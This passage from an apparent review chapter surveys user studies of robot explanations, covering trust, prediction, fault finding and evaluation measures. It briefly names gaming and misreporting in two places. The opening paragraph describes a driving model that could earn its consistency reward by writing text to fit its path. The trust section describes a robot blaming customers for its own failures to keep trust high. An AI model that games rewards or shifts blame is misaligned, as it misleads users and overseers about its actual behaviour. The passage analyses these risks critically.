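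Rewarding consistency between text and movement carries a related risk. Foutter's driving model could earn its consistency reward by changing its path to fit its text, or by writing text to fit a path it was going to take anyway. Only the first would make the text a cause of the movement. Foutter and colleagues could distinguish the two by changing the manoeuvre in the text while keeping the picture the same. They could run this test before and after training and compare how often the path changed.

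## Whether explanations help people

HEXAR's answers nearly always gave the true cause of a failure, but no user tried to act on them. A true explanation may still be too long, too technical or too late to help. Researchers can find out whether an explanation helps only by giving it to people and measuring the effect.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a two-armed Baxter robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. People demonstrated the task wearing a glove with 26 force sensors, because video alone doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing on a cap. They opened a bottle with no lock 29 times, one with a push-and-twist cap 23 times and one with a pinch-and-twist cap 12 times.

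From these 64 demonstrations the researchers built two models. The symbolic planner treats each demonstration as a sentence whose words are actions, such as "grasp, push, twist, pull". A program works out a grammar from the sentences, meaning a set of rules for which sequences are valid and how likely each one is. The planner then estimates

P(next action | actions so far, grammar)

The touch-based model is a neural network. A gripper and a human hand produce very different readings, so the network converts the gripper's position and forces into an estimate of the equivalent state of a human hand. It then predicts what a person would do next:

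P(next action | current forces, current action)

The full controller searches for the action with the highest combined probability under the two models. Suppose the planner gives a push a probability of 0.6 and a pinch 0.4, while the touch-based model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.12 for the push and 0.32 for the pinch, so the robot pinches the cap.

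The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times, including two that were not in the demonstrations. It succeeded significantly more often when it used the planner and the touch-based model together than when it used either one alone. The two models did about equally well overall, but the planner was slightly better on the bottle with no lock and the touch-based model was better on the pinch-and-twist cap.

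### Five groups of students

Edmonds and colleagues then recruited 163 psychology students and analysed the results of 150, with 30 in each of five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos, in which the robot opened a bottle once and failed once. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw a live diagram of the planner's choices, a live picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force increased, or both. After each video, the last group read a short summary that the researchers had written themselves. According to one summary, the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times.

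The students rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new, successful attempt without any explanation. The video paused after each action, and they chose the robot's next action from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

| Explanation | Trust (0–100) | Correct predictions |
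|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Touch picture | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Planner diagram | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Both | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The planner diagram, with or without the touch picture, significantly improved trust and prediction. The touch picture alone improved neither. The text summary improved prediction but not trust, which fits poorly with the researchers' view that prediction accuracy is a measure of trust.

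The evidence about prediction is stronger than the evidence about trust. Five groups make 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 possible pairs, and with so many comparisons some differences may look significant by chance. A common, strict correction divides the usual threshold by the number of comparisons:

0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005

The planner diagram's effect on prediction passes this test (p = 0.004), as does the effect of both displays together (p = 0.002). None of the differences in trust pass (p = 0.019 to 0.030). An overall test across the five groups did find a significant effect on trust, so the explanations probably affected trust, but it is less clear which ones did.

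### The best component was not the best explanation

Adding the touch-based model to the planner clearly improved the robot's performance, but adding the touch picture to the planner diagram raised trust by only 0.7 points, from 81.9 to 82.6. Edmonds and colleagues concluded that the components that most improve a robot's performance are not necessarily the ones whose explanations most improve trust, and that developers should include both kinds.

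This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The touch-based model did not outperform the planner overall. It did better on the pinch-and-twist cap, but the sample summary mentions pushing and twisting, which suggests that the students watched a different bottle. The touch picture was also a poor explanation of the touch-based model. It showed the forces on the gripper but not which action the network predicted from them, and the researchers excluded 13 students who could not read it. A label such as "cap pressed down, twist next" might have worked much better.

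A manufacturer that chose explanations by their trust ratings would probably leave out the touch data. An engineer investigating why the robot had failed to pinch a cap would then lack the record she needed most.

### When people want an explanation

The students in this experiment could not choose whether to receive an explanation. Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, showed 186 people 16 videos and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. The videos, listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, covered seven situations: success, errors, clumsy or inefficient behaviour, uncertainty, inability, unforeseen circumstances and breaches of social norms, such as keeping the wrong distance from a person.

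An explanation of why the robot had acted that way was one of the two highest-rated responses in every situation except ordinary success. Apologies and requests for help were useful in far fewer situations. The researchers found no significant link between these preferences and people's general attitudes to robots, so manufacturers may not need separate policies for enthusiasts and sceptics. But the participants judged short videos, and someone who had lived with a robot for a month might want fewer explanations.

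*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* looked at surprise more closely. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) robots run on explicit beliefs, goals and plans, like those Koeman and colleagues worked with. The 2025 study gave 33 people from universities written scenarios about a kitchen robot. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, so someone with a 50% chance of wanting one would have a 77% chance if they were one point more surprised.

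In one scenario, a user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first. Participants rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5:

| Content | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
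| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

The low score for the goal fits Miller's account of contrastive questions. The user already knows that the robot's goal is to load the cups, and that goal would explain going to the table just as well as going to the dishwasher.

### A rule for when to explain and what to include

The same study turned these results into two algorithms. For every action a, the robot keeps a set N(a) of the actions that the user expects to follow it. Before doing b after a, it applies a simple rule:

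explain b if b is not in N(a)

It then adds b to the set, so it explains each pair of actions only once. A developer can fill the sets in advance with common pairs, such as opening a door and going through it, or leave them empty so that the robot explains everything the first time. Each user can have separate sets, because somebody who did not give the order may find different actions surprising.

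To choose the content, the program collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and any larger plans that contain it. It then goes through the next actions until it reaches one that will change one of those conditions. In the kitchen, the condition is that the dishwasher is closed, and opening the door changes it. The explanation could be "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going over to open it."

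The timing rule is easy to program but crude. Stopping often follows driving, so the delivery robot would not explain its stop in the doorway, even though stopping there was surprising. Once the robot had explained a stop caused by a person, it would not explain a later stop caused by a broken sensor. The algorithms have run only in a simulated household, and nobody has tested whether the explanations help users.

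### Predicting whether a robot will succeed

An owner may want to know in advance whether a robot can do a job. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of information with 101 people, after excluding 11 others. Two concerned the task itself, and were an estimate of the robot's success rate and a description of how it would probably fail. The other two were the robot's success rate and a description of its failures in past attempts at a similar task. Each participant judged 16 tasks with different combinations of this information, then watched a real robot succeed or fail at each.

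| Information | Found it useful | Significantly improved predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 79% | Yes |
| Likely failure | 63% | No |
| Success rate on a similar task | 84% | No |
| Past failure on a similar task | 71% | No |

The information that most participants found useful did not significantly improve their predictions. Even with the estimated success rate, participants predicted correctly only 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded at about 66% of the tasks on average, so a person who always predicted success would have done slightly better.

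The poor results were partly due to the scoring. Participants made no outright predictions, and the researchers counted "neutral" answers about the robot's chances as predictions of failure. The test also undervalued descriptions of failures. Knowing that a robot tends to drop vases may not help someone predict whether it will drop a particular vase, but it might persuade them to stand close enough to catch it.

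People may predict a robot's behaviour better if they practise. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught participants how two simulated robots behave, such as how far a delivery taxi will detour to avoid mud. Correcting wrong demonstrations and explaining their reasoning helped participants remember the robots' behaviour. The participants who predicted it best were those who tried to work out what each robot was rewarded and penalised for.

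### Finding out what went wrong

The largest benefit comes from a fault-finding test in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025). Researchers changed a software agent's surroundings and asked participants to identify the cause of its trouble by combining objects and verbs from two lists. The percentages are consistent with groups of 37 people who received explanations and 33 who did not.

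| Change | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All | 64.9% | 26.5% |

In this case, participants with explanations both performed better and were more satisfied. However, they chose from lists, which is easier than diagnosing a real robot, and most people still missed the cause when the object was not essential. They also did not have to repair anything. The experiment that comes closest to a repair is by Zawalski and colleagues, who had people correct a robot's written reasoning through ChatGPT.

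Explanations can leave people sure of a wrong answer. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants used explanations to work out which goal a software agent was pursuing. With one method, more confident participants were more often right, but with another, the most confident were the least accurate. An engineer using the second method might misread an explanation without realising it and spend a day repairing the wrong part.

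### Trust in a robot that has failed

Edmonds and colleagues treated higher trust as a success, but all their students had watched the same robot fail in one of two videos. The planner diagram did not improve the robot's ability to open bottles. Whether the extra trust was justified depends on the robot's actual success rate, which the students did not know.

*Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025) describes two online studies with 600 participants in total. In the second, people watched a robot fail at a task. Those who heard it explain the failure straight afterwards thought significantly better of it, although they had no evidence that it would do better next time.

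*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how people's trust in a robot changes after it fails to make a delivery. After a long explanation that included what the robot was doing to fix the problem, high trust stayed high with a probability of 0.74 and low trust became high with a probability of 0.10. No other message was more likely to repair low trust, but a denial that shifted the blame was better at maintaining high trust. If the robot was at fault, the denial protected trust that the failure should have reduced. A company that chose messages by their effect on trust could therefore have its robot blame customers for the robot's own failures.

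Restoring trust is sometimes appropriate. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained itself, but it recovered better over time when the robot did. That recovery may have been reasonable, because a robot that is busy with something more urgent has not malfunctioned.

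To distinguish justified trust from overtrust, researchers would need to show some participants explanations from a reliable robot and others explanations from a faulty one. Good explanations should raise trust in the reliable robot and lower it in the faulty one. In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues point out that trust should also fall when an explanation reveals that a robot did the right thing for the wrong reason.

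### Four ways to judge an explanation

Researchers mean different things when they report that an explanation works:

| Measure | Typical test | Why a good score is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People rate how clear, complete or useful it is | It may be false or no help with the task |
| Trust | People rate the robot, or researchers observe how much they rely on it | The robot may be unreliable |
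| Task performance | People predict the robot, find a fault or finish a job | A false explanation can sometimes help too |
| Faithfulness | Researchers change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes | People may not understand it |

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) used them to compare three designs. One scored significantly higher than the others on some questions, such as completeness, but its lead on how dependable the robot seemed was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings measure only people's opinions and call for tests of what people can do with an explanation.

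People may not report their own trust accurately. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) gave participants a second task to do while they supervised a robot. This revealed changes in trust that the participants' survey answers did not, and showed that the effect of an explanation wore off after several trials.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared full explanations with contrastive ones and found that two measures gave different results. For example, an office robot uses its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the robot prefers the kitchen to the shop. Explaining why it didn't borrow someone else's card takes only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to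 use it.

Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone in three scenarios each. They received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

In two of the six scenarios, participants preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one when they saw both. But in those scenarios, people who had received the full explanation were less likely to believe the system had done the right thing than people who had received no explanation. Winikoff regards both systems as trustworthy, so people lost confidence that the systems deserved. A designer who had measured only preference would have chosen the full explanation for both scenarios.

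Winikoff suspects that long explanations put people off. In one of the two scenarios, the contrastive version had a different weakness. It explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants who hadn't thought of tossing may have wanted to know why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. Winikoff proposes letting users state the alternative they have in mind.
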